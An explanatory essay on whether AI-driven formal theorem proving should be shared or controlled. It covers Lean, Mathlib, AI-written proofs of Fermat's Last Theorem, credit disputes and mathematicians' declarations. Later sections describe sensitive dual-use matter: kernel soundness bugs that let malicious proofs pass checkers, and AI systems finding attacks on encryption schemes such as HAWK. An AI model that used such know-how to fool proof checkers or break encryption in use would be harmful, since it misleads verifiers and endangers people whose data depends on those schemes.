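# Should automated formal reasoning be a shared commons or a controlled technology?

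## What a proof system is made of and what could be shared or controlled

Automated formal reasoning is the use of computers to find and check mathematical proofs. A formal proof is written in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. People, and now AI systems, write these proofs in software called proof assistants, such as the widely used Lean and Rocq. For decades, a team of specialists could spend years on a single large theorem. In 2026, AI systems began to do work of that size in days or weeks.

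The change matters outside mathematics. Engineers use formal proofs to show that a program does what its designers intended, and the mathematical skill needed to find proofs also helps people find weaknesses in encryption. The change therefore raises a policy question that hardly arose while the tools were slow. Should automated formal reasoning be a commons, meaning a resource that a community shares and maintains under its own rules, or a controlled technology, meaning one whose transfer, publication or use needs a government's permission? The question is hard to answer as it stands because "automated formal reasoning" covers a programming language, data centers and a text file containing a proof.

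### One theorem, from statement to verdict

Students learn in school that the sum of two even numbers is even. Stating and proving this in Lean takes a few lines with its main library, Mathlib, loaded.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The statement runs from the word `theorem` to `:= by`. It introduces two natural numbers, `m` and `n`, names the assumptions that they are even `hm` and `hn`, and ends with the claim. The rest is the proof. Mathlib counts a number as even when it equals some number added to itself, so the first line of the proof unpacks `hm` into a number `a` and the fact `ha` that m = a + a. The second line does the same for `n`. The last line supplies a + b as the number that gives m + n when added to itself, and leaves the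 arithmetic to `omega`, a small program for simple equations and inequalities like this one.

A prover, an AI model plus the search program around it, starts with only the statement. Suppose its first attempt ends with `exact ⟨a, by omega⟩`. Lean rejects the line and reports that `omega` could not derive m + n = a + a. The search program passes that error back to the model, the next attempt uses a + b, and the file compiles.

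Commands like `omega` generate a long, fully explicit proof object. Nothing the model or `omega` produces is certified until a small core program, called the kernel or checker, goes through this object and confirms that it proves exactly the stated theorem. If a bug in `omega` produced a faulty object, the kernel would reject it. *Lecture 14* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms.

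Even this toy case involves seven separate things. The first three are the language of the statement, the checker, and the library that supplied the definition of "even". The AI side adds the prover's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the search program that runs the loop of attempts and error messages, and the computing power for both. The last is the finished proof, a text file that anyone with the language, the checker and the library can recheck.

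### Finding is costly, checking is cheap

For a theorem this small, finding and checking a proof both take moments. As theorems get harder, the time needed to find a proof grows faster than the time needed to check it. Axiom, a company that builds AI provers, reported that finding a 652-line proof for the first problem of the 2025 Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest, took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

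Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain the gap between checking a proof and finding one in logical terms. Let R(a, w) mean "w is a proof of the sentence a", which a program can always finish checking. The claim that a has a proof then has the form ∃w R(a, w), which logicians call a Σ₁ statement. A single w that passes the check establishes the claim, and one can bound the number of steps in the check beforehand. The result is the same whether w came from a professor, a language model or a random generator. In general, no such bound exists for the search for w.

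Kang and Kim also prove that a better searcher does not remove this limit. If a prover is allowed a fixed number of attempts, every "yes" it returns is correct, but where no general procedure can decide which sentences have proofs, it will return "no" for infinitely many that do have one. A stronger model tries good candidates earlier and finds more proofs in the same number of attempts, but its failure to find a proof still doesn't show that none exists. Readers therefore need almost no trust in a laboratory that publishes a proof, but a good deal in one that reports "our prover looked and found no flaw."

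Checking proofs with a kernel lets people use proofs from sources they distrust. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) ran two companies' provers, Aristotle and Aleph, on production cryptographic code. Lean's kernel checked every proof, so they did not have to audit either model. A regulator could check a proof from a company it was investigating in the same way, and a government could check one from a rival state.

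This independence has conditions. The first is that someone has to read the formal statement and check that it matches the intended theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and three zeros satisfy the equation. The kernel would block any proof of that line, but it cannot detect that the line differs from what Fermat meant.

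Someone also has to check which axioms a proof uses. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny file that Lean marked as correct. The security company had found a string function whose logical definition and compiled code gave different answers. Using a command that accepts the compiled code's result as true, it derived a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. The kernel was not at fault. Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms exposes the trick at once, because the list contains an extra entry showing that the proof relies on trusting the compiler.

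The kernel can fail too, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs in it. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* in the Lean Language Reference (2026) treats it as minor, because an attacker needed to run malicious code inside the same process as the kernel, and because comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from doubtful sources, was immune. The other, more serious bug allowed Ramana Kumar to publish an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain falsehood, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report, according to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* in the Lean Language Reference (2026) acknowledges that this bug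 got past comparator. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have the bug, but it had recently had a different one, and Kumar showed that one malicious proof could exploit both.

The developers are responding by investing in more independent checkers, and the Lean Kernel Arena publishes a test suite for them. This remedy depends on openness. Outsiders found and reported these faults in code that anyone could read and run. A secret official checker would probably have had just as many faults, with fewer people looking for them.

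Checking a formal proof can still take substantial computing resources. When Buzzard tried to compile the largest Lean proof of the summer on a personal machine, it ran out of memory.

### Provers and models that reason in prose

AI systems do mathematics in two ways. A formal prover writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called a kernel checks it. A general AI model can also write a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, as in a journal article, but then a competent reader has to check it, which is slow. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

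Lean code published with a paper does not necessarily cover the paper's main result. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code does not even state the main result. One of those papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" would have wrongly concluded that the code covered the main result.

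Formal provers used to be specialised models trained on Lean, but that is changing. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) shows how little one now needs to add to a general model. In its program, the model proposes a proof and Lean compiles it. If compilation fails, the program adds the errors to running notes that the model uses on its next try. If it succeeds, a second model checks that the theorem is unchanged. Without this loop, the general models tested proved about 5% of a sample of Putnam problems in twenty independent tries each. Inside the loop, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 54.7% of the full set in a single run of up to 50 rounds. DeepSeek's specialised prover had proved 7.1% with 1,024 tries. The average cost across all tests was $12.60 per problem, including failures.

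Specialised systems were still competitive. Seed-Prover 1.5, which is much heavier, reached 87.9% on the same benchmark. But these models date from late 2025, and general models have improved a great deal since. Requena and colleagues expect their simple loop to perform better as people run it with better models.

Models now combine informal and formal reasoning. A model sketches an argument in prose, breaks it into lemmas, and formalizes the doubtful ones first. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it would run a numerical simulation.

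A rule for "theorem provers" that covered only specialised models would miss some of the strongest provers. Extending it to every model that can write good Lean would bring in the leading general-purpose systems, which people also use to write software and answer email.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1995, Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which is 129 pages long. Buzzard's project at Imperial College is funded from 2024 to 2029 to formalize a modern version of the proof. The plan for this phase is to assume some deep results from the 1980s.

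Between 7 and 17 August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof uses 29,511 theorems and is about 13 million lines long. People supplied the one-line statement of the goal and an occasional remark on priorities, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents ran on a general-purpose model for internal research and produced about six billion tokens.

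The search program mattered as much as the model. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the project switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory behind it, describes the platform as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents could see which statements were still open, pick one, and build on what others had finished. They also reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review, and another agent caught it by working out a case that the first reviewer had only argued about. The kernel would never have accepted a proof of that lemma, but agents could have wasted a long time looking for one.

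Anthropic's team then recompiled every theorem outside the platform and combined them into one project whose build fails if any extra axiom appears. They ran comparator and nanoda on the released files, and both accepted the proof. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. The build takes about one forty-fifth of the time the search took and needs no AI model. It still requires far more computing power than a laptop has, and Buzzard could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him access to a machine of that size.

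The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that the result shows a great deal about what formalization can now do but nothing about mathematics. Wiles had already found the proof, and the result reduced the effort needed to be certain that it is correct.

The second case is larger and involved more human direction. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and ended with 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors found in the published literature were small, but 34 departures from the record needed real attention. The most substantial concerned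 a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to use a different argument from the published one (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

The weak point here is the theorem's statement. Understanding what it asserts requires understanding some 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that fit no infinite family. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. According to Buzzard, the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works.

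The Chinese science journalist 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, described another team, mostly from Tsinghua University in Beijing, that was working toward the same classification. By August, its AI system had formalized four major theorems on the way there, in seven months and about 994,000 lines of code. Fifteen people had needed six years for the first of those theorems. The team was still far from the full classification when Axiom finished, but its work shows that no one country has this ability to itself.

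### A separate choice for each part

"Shared" can mean several things, and proof systems include an example of each. In economics, a public good is something that is hard to stop people from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A published proof comes close. Open access here means that anyone may take a thing, whether or not anyone maintains it. A commons has people who maintain it and rules about what can be added.

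Anthropic's Fermat proof is open to everyone on the code-hosting site GitHub, but it is not part of the Mathlib commons and could not be in its published form. About two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat, word for word, a statement from another file. Over 900 files exceed Mathlib's length limit, and one upgrade of Lean and Mathlib required changes to 26% of the proof files. Mathlib also requires contributors to understand anything an AI system has written for them. Its reviewers' attention is scarce, with more than 2,600 proposed changes already open in mid-2026, and a contribution of 13 million lines would use up that attention.

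Private ownership is another possibility. A model that a company keeps to itself is closed, but it is a controlled technology only if government permission is required.

| Part | Who holds it today | Can others copy it? | Sharing would mean | Controlling would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The public; a non-profit organisation develops Lean | Yes, freely | Carrying on as now | Licences for something users everywhere already have |
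| Checker | The public, in several independent versions | Yes; outsiders have rewritten it from scratch | Public tests and more independent checkers | Verdicts that outsiders may be unable to repeat |
| Library | Mathlib's community; companies also publish large libraries | Yes, but upkeep takes people | Common standards and support for reviewers | Permission to publish or export certain theorems |
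| Prover weights | AI companies hold the strongest; anyone can download some weaker ones | Yes, once the file is out | Open weights, or access through an online service | A licence before release or transfer |
| Search program | Companies, universities and open-source projects | Yes; a good description may be enough to rebuild one | Publication of the code | Licences for source code and perhaps for know-how |
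| Computing power | Mostly cloud and AI companies | No; someone has to build or rent it | Grants of machine time, or a shared facility | Licences for chips and for remote use |
| Finished proofs | The finder, until publication | Yes, and nobody can recall them | Open repositories | Review before publication, or secrecy |

The case for control is weakest in the first two rows. Lean is open source, and de Moura (2026) stresses in *The State of Lean* that users can export its proofs for independent checking. A government that restricted the checker could not recall the copies already in wide circulation, and it would make it harder for people to confirm one another's safety proofs.

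Restrictions on weights and computing power could still be effective, because the strongest models remain on their owners' machines and computing power requires physical hardware that cannot be copied like a file. Customers can use a strong prover without having its weights. In a small experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which concerns sums of three primes, in three days. The owner can withdraw this access later, unless it has released the weights.

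A choice about one part also affects the others. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of some 16 million lines that the company built with its own AI agents. The library builds on Lean, Mathlib and an open reference work to which hundreds of mathematicians had contributed over two decades. Finished proofs can also be used to train provers, and DeepSeek's developers trained theirs partly on its own successful subproofs. If a government licensed weights but left libraries and proofs open, it would restrict one set of provers while developers could still use the open material to build the next.

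## How mathematicians share proofs, libraries and provers

Much of the open material that developers use to build provers comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library. A small group of mathematicians and computer scientists started it in 2017, and it now has more than two million lines and well over 500 contributors. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mapped a 2025 version to train a search tool and found more than 275,000 definitions, theorems and other entries, with 6.5 million links between them. The proofs that AI agents wrote of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups are much longer, but each was written to reach a single goal. Mathlib's contributors write for strangers who will build on their work, so they have had to develop rules for doing so.

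### How a theorem gets into Mathlib

Suppose a newcomer offers Mathlib the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. They might first ask on Zulip, the community's public chat forum, whether anyone wants it. They then copy the library on GitHub, add the theorem and open a pull request, a proposal to merge the change. Automated programs compile the library with the new theorem and flag style violations.

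The theorem would pass these tests, but reviewers would still turn it down. Mathlib already has it as `Even.add`, in a form that covers every system with a well-behaved addition, not just the natural numbers. A second, narrower version would only give later users more to search through. The kernel checks that the proof is correct before any person looks at it, so reviewers focus on whether a definition is the right one, whether the statement is general enough, and whether anyone will be able to find it.

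Anyone may comment on a proposal. A group of trusted reviewers can recommend it, but only the maintainers, roughly thirty people who choose their own successors, can approve it. A bot then rebuilds the library with the change and merges it. Maintainers can refuse any change, and a proposal can also fail because nobody reviews it.

Merged code needs long-term upkeep. Lean changes often, and contributors regularly rename or generalise old material, so somebody has to repair whatever breaks. Mathlib keeps an old name working for some months after a change to give other projects time to adapt. Chen and colleagues found that a tenth of the entries receive 56% of all the links, so a change to a basic definition can affect many other entries. Requena and colleagues warn that an AI prover may also soon lose its practical use because new versions of Lean and Mathlib come out so fast.

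Mathlib's maintainers can reject contributions during review, but they cannot stop anyone from using the library. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the material, including inside a closed product. People who redistribute it must keep the copyright and licence notices, but they do not have to publish what they build. Contributors keep their copyright but cannot withdraw the permission they have given.

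Most Mathlib contributors are volunteers or academics employed to do other work. Since 2025 the Mathlib Initiative, a project of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, has paid for some of the maintenance. It and the organisation that develops Lean shared a $10 million gift from Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets. Gerko's gift makes up much of their budget, which is small for software that so many companies use.

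### Merton's norm and Ostrom's conditions

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why scientists share. In a 1942 essay, he described four norms of science, including "communism", or common ownership of findings. He argued that discoveries belong to the community because they come from collaboration among past and present scientists. In his account, discoverers keep only a claim to recognition, which they can make only by publishing, so they give up their results in return for credit.

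Merton was describing how scientists shared findings, and he did not claim that they already shared their instruments in the same way. He saw that the norm of sharing clashed with treating technology as private property, and noted that some scientists had patented their inventions to keep them available to the public.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems to learn why some shared resources last for centuries while others collapse. She identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet, and Mathlib meets them fairly well.

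| Ostrom's condition | Mathlib's practice | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Only maintainers can merge, but anyone can submit and so use up reviewers' time | In part |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits | Style rules suit a single connected library; the heaviest users need not review or pay | In part |
| Those affected can help change the rules | Anyone can argue in public; maintainers decide | Mostly |
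| Monitoring by users, or by people answerable to them | Automated builds catch broken code, and reviewers are users themselves; undisclosed AI text is hard to detect | Mostly |
| Penalties that start small | Reviewers ask for changes, then close the proposal; moderators can exclude repeat offenders | Mostly |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Public discussion, then a decision by maintainers; the losing side may copy the library and go its own way | Yes |
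| Outside authorities accept the community's right to organise | Governments have left Mathlib to run itself | Yes, so far |
| Layers of organisation in larger systems | Lean has its own developers, and many separate projects build on Mathlib under their own rules | Yes |

The two weakest rows both concern a shortage of reviewers' attention. People can use up that attention, as farmers can use up the water in a canal, but they can't use up Mathlib's theorems. For years the difficulty of writing Lean kept the number of proposals down, so the community never needed a formal limit. Now someone with a good model can produce a thousand lines in minutes that a reviewer may need hours to judge. Mathlib requires contributors to understand their AI-written material in an attempt to restore the old barrier, but enforcing this rule also takes reviewers' time. Ostrom's cases suggest stricter remedies,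 such as capping each person's open proposals or requiring people to review others' work before submitting more of their own.

The row on outside authorities could change quickly. Mathlib's working copy is on GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft and has to obey US sanctions. In 2019 GitHub restricted the accounts of users in Iran, Syria and Crimea, though they could still reach public code. It restored full service in Iran in 2021, after the US government gave it a licence. Contributors could move Mathlib to another host, since many of them have complete copies. Moving the discussions and the review queue would be harder.

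### The case for sharing across borders

The economic argument for sharing is that a lemma takes effort to write once but almost none to reuse, so keeping people in other countries from using it wastes value without saving anything. A formal proof also depends on the exact definitions beneath it, so two countries that built separate libraries would have to translate theorems before exchanging them. They would also find it harder to check each other's claims about software.

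Contributors already work across borders. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist in Bonn, asked for a formal check of a theorem whose proof he did not fully trust. Johan Commelin in Freiburg and Adam Topaz in Canada led the group that finished it in 2022, and parts of their work went into Mathlib. Such projects often publish a "blueprint", a map of the definitions and lemmas still needed, so that someone in another country can work on one. Chen and colleagues collected 53 blueprints containing 3,805 entries in total, more than a quarter of which had no formal version yet.

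The kernel faults of July 2026 support the claim that many readers find more errors, because outsiders found them in public code. But someone has to read the code after it is published. Axiom's definitions of the finite simple groups are also public, and perhaps nobody outside the company has read them carefully yet. Mathlib's advantage in finding errors comes from use as much as from publication, since people who build on a bad definition soon run into trouble with it.

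### Private provers and the race for credit

AI companies value formal mathematics because it is useful for training models. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer can check formal proofs without human oversight. A developer can therefore have a model attempt many problems, use the kernel to check its proofs, and train the model on the results. Some systems also generate their own problems. Requena and colleagues describe a design in which one model invents theorems that are only just provable and another tries to prove them, so the problems get harder as the prover improves. Many developers hope that skill at proving theorems will carry over to reasoning in general.

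The library supplies training examples, and provers also search it while they work. When Requena and colleagues studied their own agent's failures, they found that the largest source of errors was picking the wrong Mathlib theorem or command, or misusing the right one. Blueprints, which people publish to coordinate volunteers, can also serve as training data. Chen and colleagues trained their search tool on both Mathlib and the blueprints, and it raised one open prover's score on a standard test from 49.9% to 54.0%.

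Prover developers vary in how much they share in return. Requena and colleagues released their agent as open source. They also note that Aleph, the prover then leading the Putnam benchmark, had no public paper describing its design in detail. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American. None of this takes anything away from Mathlib. The companies' use of it is legal under the licence, and some of them give back large formal libraries, but they do not have to help maintain it.

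The greater danger may be to Merton's bargain, in which people share because they expect credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year privately using AI models on equations that describe fluids. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives the dates. By Buckmaster's account, Lean accepted their first AI-generated proof on 22 August, and the pair then began turning it into readable papers. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on several of them. In 88 hours, about 10,000 agents reached a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that a smooth fluid flow under a smooth outside force can break down. OpenAI announced it on 8 September. The two sides give different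 accounts of their private conversations, but the timing alone shows the difficulty, because OpenAI produced and announced its result while the pair were working on the exposition that mathematicians say they value most.

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort on a problem. He added that people may therefore have reason to stop sharing promising research directions at all. If mathematicians did that, the commons would shrink even though every published theorem stayed free. Blueprints would be among the first things at risk, because they show everyone what a team is about to prove.

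### What the two declarations ask for

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a statement, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argue that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. Solving a problem used to indicate new understanding, which others would then simplify and teach. They fear that this will no longer be true if answers are mass-produced. They also object to rushed announcements that leave no time to cite earlier work. However, they accept that AI could speed up genuine understanding.

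The statement's only demand is that mathematicians, AI companies and society address these issues urgently. It does not propose a pause, a disclosure rule or a change in who may use the models, or mention open provers. Within five days it had more than 7,200 signatories, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao's signature drew attention because he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months earlier.

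The Leiden Declaration came first, on 2 June, and is much more specific. It grew out of a conference in the Netherlands with about 60 participants from 10 countries. The International Mathematical Union endorses it, and the Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page has listed 4,443 names. It makes separate requests of four groups:

- **Mathematicians** should disclose the tools and computing they used, take full responsibility for correctness, keep authorship human, and consider non-proprietary tools even where these are slower.
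- **Mathematical organisations and funders** should insist on peer review, oppose the use of papers as training data without consent, and support research laboratories that are independent of industry.
- **Governments** should regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing.
- **Companies** that work with mathematicians should meet the standards the declaration sets for everyone else, and let employees speak openly about company policy.

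The declaration calls for public alternatives to proprietary technology, but it does not call for companies to open their provers. A government could build a public prover while every private one stayed closed. The declaration also states that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument, but this principle leaves open how someone found the argument. The demand for consent has limited force for Mathlib, since the Apache licence already lets companies use the library. It matters more for journal articles, where authors and publishers can still negotiate.

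Other bodies came closer to asking for access. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) celebrated the result but called it "a major problem" that OpenAI had used an internal model not generally available to others. An advisory group formed to counsel OpenAI on its mathematical results went further, advising that laboratories would ideally not test advanced problems on models the wider scientific community cannot access. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, reproduces the passage. Even this advice does not call for open weights, since a company could comply by selling access to a model before using it on famous problems.

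Mathematicians also disagree about what the commons should hold. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that there is a crisis but rejects the idea that understanding is everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, Gowers writes, and others solve problems in order to understand. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, discloses early, free access to OpenAI's models but no payment. If a mathematician mainly wants to know what is true, a machine-written proof that the kernel accepts is a full contribution as soon as someone publishes it, but a mathematician who mainly wants insight needs people to work through the proof first. Most of that work remains to be done for the Fermat proof.

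### Replies from the companies, and who signs the paper

In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI answered the Leiden signatories directly, arguing that putting human names on a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent both the system's part and the nature of human work. OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts and helped formalize the proofs, and the company accepted responsibility for their correctness. This position meets the declaration's concern about responsibility but not its rule about authorship.

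*Quick clarification on authorship*, a post in Silicon Reckoner, the newsletter of Michael Harris, who helped draft the declaration, objects that OpenAI's position also contradicts the authorship policy of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading publisher in computer science. Practice seems to differ between companies. The Navier–Stokes paper names OpenAI as the author, as the European Mathematical Society points out. When Anthropic announced its own disproof of a conjecture that an OpenAI model had already refuted, a commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that "Claude" was now an author too. OpenAI's practice at least names someone who can answer for a mistake, since a model cannot retract a paper or reply to a complaint about a missing citation.

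In one of two responses published by Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gave a signed reply to the Fields medallists' statement. Nguyen points out that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they have not fully understood, and sees formally verified machine proofs as another tool. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, criticises the statement on different grounds, arguing that universities and journals spent decades rewarding people for output, so it is odd to blame machines for producing a lot of it. Doğan's point applies to Mathlib too, because a hiring committee can count papers more easily than it can value two years of careful reviewing.

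### From shared theorems to open provers

Even if theorems belong to everyone, it does not follow that provers should be open, because a prover is an instrument rather than a finding like a theorem. Astronomers publish the positions of stars without having to let everybody use their telescopes. The argument from shared theorems to open provers needs a further premise about provers themselves, and there are several to choose from.

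Anyone with the proof assistant's kernel and enough memory can check a formal proof without the tool that found it. Claims about the search are harder to verify, such as a company's report that its model worked without human help. To test those, outsiders need access to the model or its records, though giving an inspector temporary access might be enough.

Another possible argument is that people who build on a commons owe it their tools in return. Mathlib's contributors agreed to a licence that sets no such condition. They may still have a moral complaint, because, as the Leiden Declaration observes, many mathematicians never expected their work to end up in systems of this kind. But developers could meet any such obligation by paying reviewers, lending machine time or tidying AI-written proofs until Mathlib can accept them. Any of these would probably help the library more than releasing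 model weights that few volunteers could afford to run.

Fairness is a better argument. If only two or three companies can use the strongest provers, everyone else competes for the same problems at a severe disadvantage, and the Navier–Stokes episode suggests this is already happening. The argument supports wide access, which a company can provide through an online service and a government through a public laboratory. It supports open weights only to the extent that people cannot rely on the service, since its owner may withdraw it or refuse it to users in some countries.

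Each of these arguments also needs a premise about harm. Even the open-science principles that the Leiden Declaration invokes have exceptions. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on open science accepts proportionate restrictions for reasons such as national security, privacy and intellectual property. Sharing a prover goes further than publishing a theorem, because it gives everyone the means to look for new facts, and some of those could be weaknesses in the encryption that other people depend on.

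## How a mathematical result becomes an attack on encryption

The strongest case for controlling automated reasoning comes from encryption. Banks, hospitals and armies rely on a few encryption schemes, and nobody has proved any of the widely used ones secure. People trust them because many experts have tried to break them and failed. An AI system that is better at mathematics than those experts might succeed.

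A mathematical discovery has to get through several stages before it threatens anyone's data, and most don't. In 2026 AI systems found new attacks and faster algorithms. But according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), there was still no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use as of 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced further weaknesses without giving details.

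### From a hard problem to a working attack

Many encryption schemes rely on a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, nobody has published a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. RSA, a scheme from the 1970s that is still common, relies on this difficulty. In cryptography, a hardness assumption is the belief that such a problem takes too long to solve.

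An attack can begin when someone finds a faster algorithm for the problem. Mathematicians usually describe an algorithm's speed by how its running time grows with the size of the input, n. If the time is exponential, such as 2ⁿ, adding one to n doubles the work, so a designer can make an attack much harder with slightly longer keys. If it is polynomial, such as n³, doubling n multiplies the work by only eight, so longer keys help much less. Subexponential and quasi-polynomial algorithms fall in between. All these terms describe growth as n increases without limit, and they omit constants that can be enormous.

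Someone then has to estimate the resources the attack would need against the key sizes that people use. Cryptographers measure the computation in bits: a scheme has 128 bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ basic operations, so each lost bit halves the attacker's work. A full estimate also covers the memory the attack needs, the encrypted data the attacker has to collect, and any quantum computer it requires. The attack can be carried out only if somebody can obtain all of these resources.

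Some claimed discoveries fail because the argument is wrong, before anyone estimates how much computation an attack would need. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a fast quantum algorithm for problems about lattices, the regular grids of points on which much post-quantum cryptography depends. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, called it an extremely big deal if correct. Readers found a bug the same month, and Chen withdrew the claim. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, posted a draft with a similar claim about a related problem. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry responded with a proof that Simon's algorithm takes exponential time. Bernstein (2026), a cryptographer, pointed out that a computer had checked their proof. Simon has since revised the paper, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn their result.

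Other results are correct but do not fit the scheme in use. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, September 2026) proves that a subexponential algorithm solves certain lattice problems. Hu warns that the analysis does not directly apply to ML-KEM, the main post-quantum standard for agreeing on secret keys. The speed-up also grows very slowly with n. The exponent in the running time is proportional to n divided by ln ln n, the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is about 1.8 when n is 512 and only 2.6 when n is a million.

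A discovery occasionally becomes a working attack. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for a US post-quantum standard, in an hour on a laptop. Their attack relied on extra information that SIKE made public, so the general problem behind the scheme may still be hard.

Attackers can also ignore the hardness assumption. Programmers make mistakes when they turn a sound scheme into code, and designers make mistakes when they build a larger system on a sound assumption. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents generate large numbers of possible attacks and threw out any that failed an exact test. The remaining attacks broke eight published constructions, including an electronic voting protocol in which voters could no longer hide how they had voted. In every case the fault was in the design built on the assumption. The designers had exposed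 something that was supposed to stay hidden, or had relied on random values that did not follow the claimed distribution.

### HAWK and seven-round AES

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of showing that a message or website is genuine. Its designers built it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of review in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, found and verified a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in computing charges.

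HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in a lattice, but did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Several copies of Mythos worked on the question together, using published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Mythos found the attack by applying existing mathematical tools more thoroughly than the human reviewers had.

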